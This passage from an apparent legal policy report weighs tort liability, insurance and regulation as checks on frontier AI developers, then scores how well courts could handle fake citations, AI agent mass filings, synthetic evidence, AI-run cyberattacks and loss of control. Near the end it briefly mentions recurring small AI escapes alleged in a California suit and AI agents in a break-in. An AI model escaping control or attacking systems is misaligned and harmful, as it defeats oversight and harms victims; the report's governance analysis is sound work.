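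The scheme also depends on near misses, and Weil concedes that it works badly if they are unlikely. In the clinical trial, $2 billion is the right sum only if every deployment of this kind ends in a judgment. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Dividing the award by the probability of a judgment, as Shavell recommends, raises it to $20 billion. That is twice what insurance tends to cover, so the developer may again be unable to pay.

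A company could also eliminate the small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem. He would make punitive damages heaviest where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This makes sense, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

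van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the article that Weil was answering, gave tort law a smaller part. According to Weil, they saw it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists, and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. He replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits everyone. He adds that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so no agency can write the rules that would do it. Liability gives the people most likely to find out a reason to look.

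Ramakrishnan's later article disputes that last claim. He defends the law of negligence and wants judges to extend it step by step. For instance, when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. But he thinks liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, because whatever they find may be used against them. He concludes that no change to the liability rules can fix this, and that government or neutral experts urgently need the power to check developers' work beforehand.

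Weil partly answers the objection, since strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. But he would base punitive damages on what the developer knew or should have known, so an engineer's memo warning of the danger would still be the victims' best evidence. The objection is strong, and a duty to test and report seems the natural response.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight, in exchange for protection from tort claims over what their customers do with the models. An outsider would then examine a model before an accident, but developers would lose part of the incentive that liability provides. Weil wants any AI safety statute to explicitly preserve tort claims, and Shavell's case for using liability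 and regulation together supports this.

Weil proposes making lawsuits the main check on AI, but he too would have legislatures set the liability rules first. He thinks litigation may establish strict liability and punitive damages too slowly to affect developers, who need to expect to pay for harm when they decide whether to take a risk. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither insure a model nor fund the risk itself could not deploy it.

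### Five features, and four problems that lack them

Five features of fake citations made them manageable for courts. The list is this report's own analysis, not a test that a court or scholar has adopted.

1. The harm occurs in court. A judge can act unprompted with powers she already has, and nobody needs to sue.
2. The wrongdoer is known and licensed. The lawyer's name is on the filing, he can usually pay, and a regulator can stop him from practising.
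3. Falsity is cheap to prove. Looking up a case takes minutes and rarely needs an expert.
4. The damage is reversible. A judge can strike out the brief and order costs, and an appeals court can set aside a ruling that relied on the fake, as one did in *Shahid v. Esaam*.
5. Cases recur. Judges can compare hundreds of them and correct a rule that fitted only the first.

The table scores four harder problems, with one point for yes, half a point for partly and none for no. For a cyberattack or a loss of control, cheap proof means proof of what happened and who is responsible.

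| Problem | Harm in court | Known and licensed | Cheap proof | Reversible | Recurs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's invented case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Mass filing by AI agents | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | 3 |
| Synthetic evidence | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | 2.5 |
| AI-run cyberattacks | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Loss of control over an advanced system | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | 1 |

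The scores are rough, and the features are not equally important. Even fake citation cases differ from one another. The court knows who a litigant without a lawyer is, but that litigant has no law licence. Exposing the misrepresentation of a real case takes legal training.

In mass filing, it is easy to show that a claimant is invented but hard to show who ran the AI agent that filed the claim, and dismissing the claims does not return the defendants' legal fees. With synthetic evidence, the party who offers a recording is known, but the person who made it may not be. Overturning a conviction that rested on fake evidence does not restore the years the defendant spent in prison. Cases involving synthetic evidence presumably recur, but judges learn only from the fakes they notice, which are the poorly made ones.

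A company can often show quickly that someone broke into its computers, but finding out who did it is much harder. Once a thief has copied data, nobody can recall it. The Hugging Face break-in was unusual because the agents belonged to a company California could sue.

Loss of control gets half a point for recurrence because small escapes recur, as California alleges in its suit. A severe accident might happen only once, and then neither Fuller's flexible precedents nor a larger sample of cases would help.

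Legislation could supply some of the missing features. An identity check would give a court the name of whoever files a claim. A licence for developers of the most capable systems would give a regulator something to revoke, as the Law Society of Ontario had with Lee. A duty to keep logs would make proof easier, and a duty to report every escape would let regulators and judges learn from the small ones. Judges could enforce these duties much as they enforce others, with orders to produce records, injunctions and contempt. No statute can make a severe accident reversible, so the most important duties for advanced systems are those that apply before anyone is harmed.
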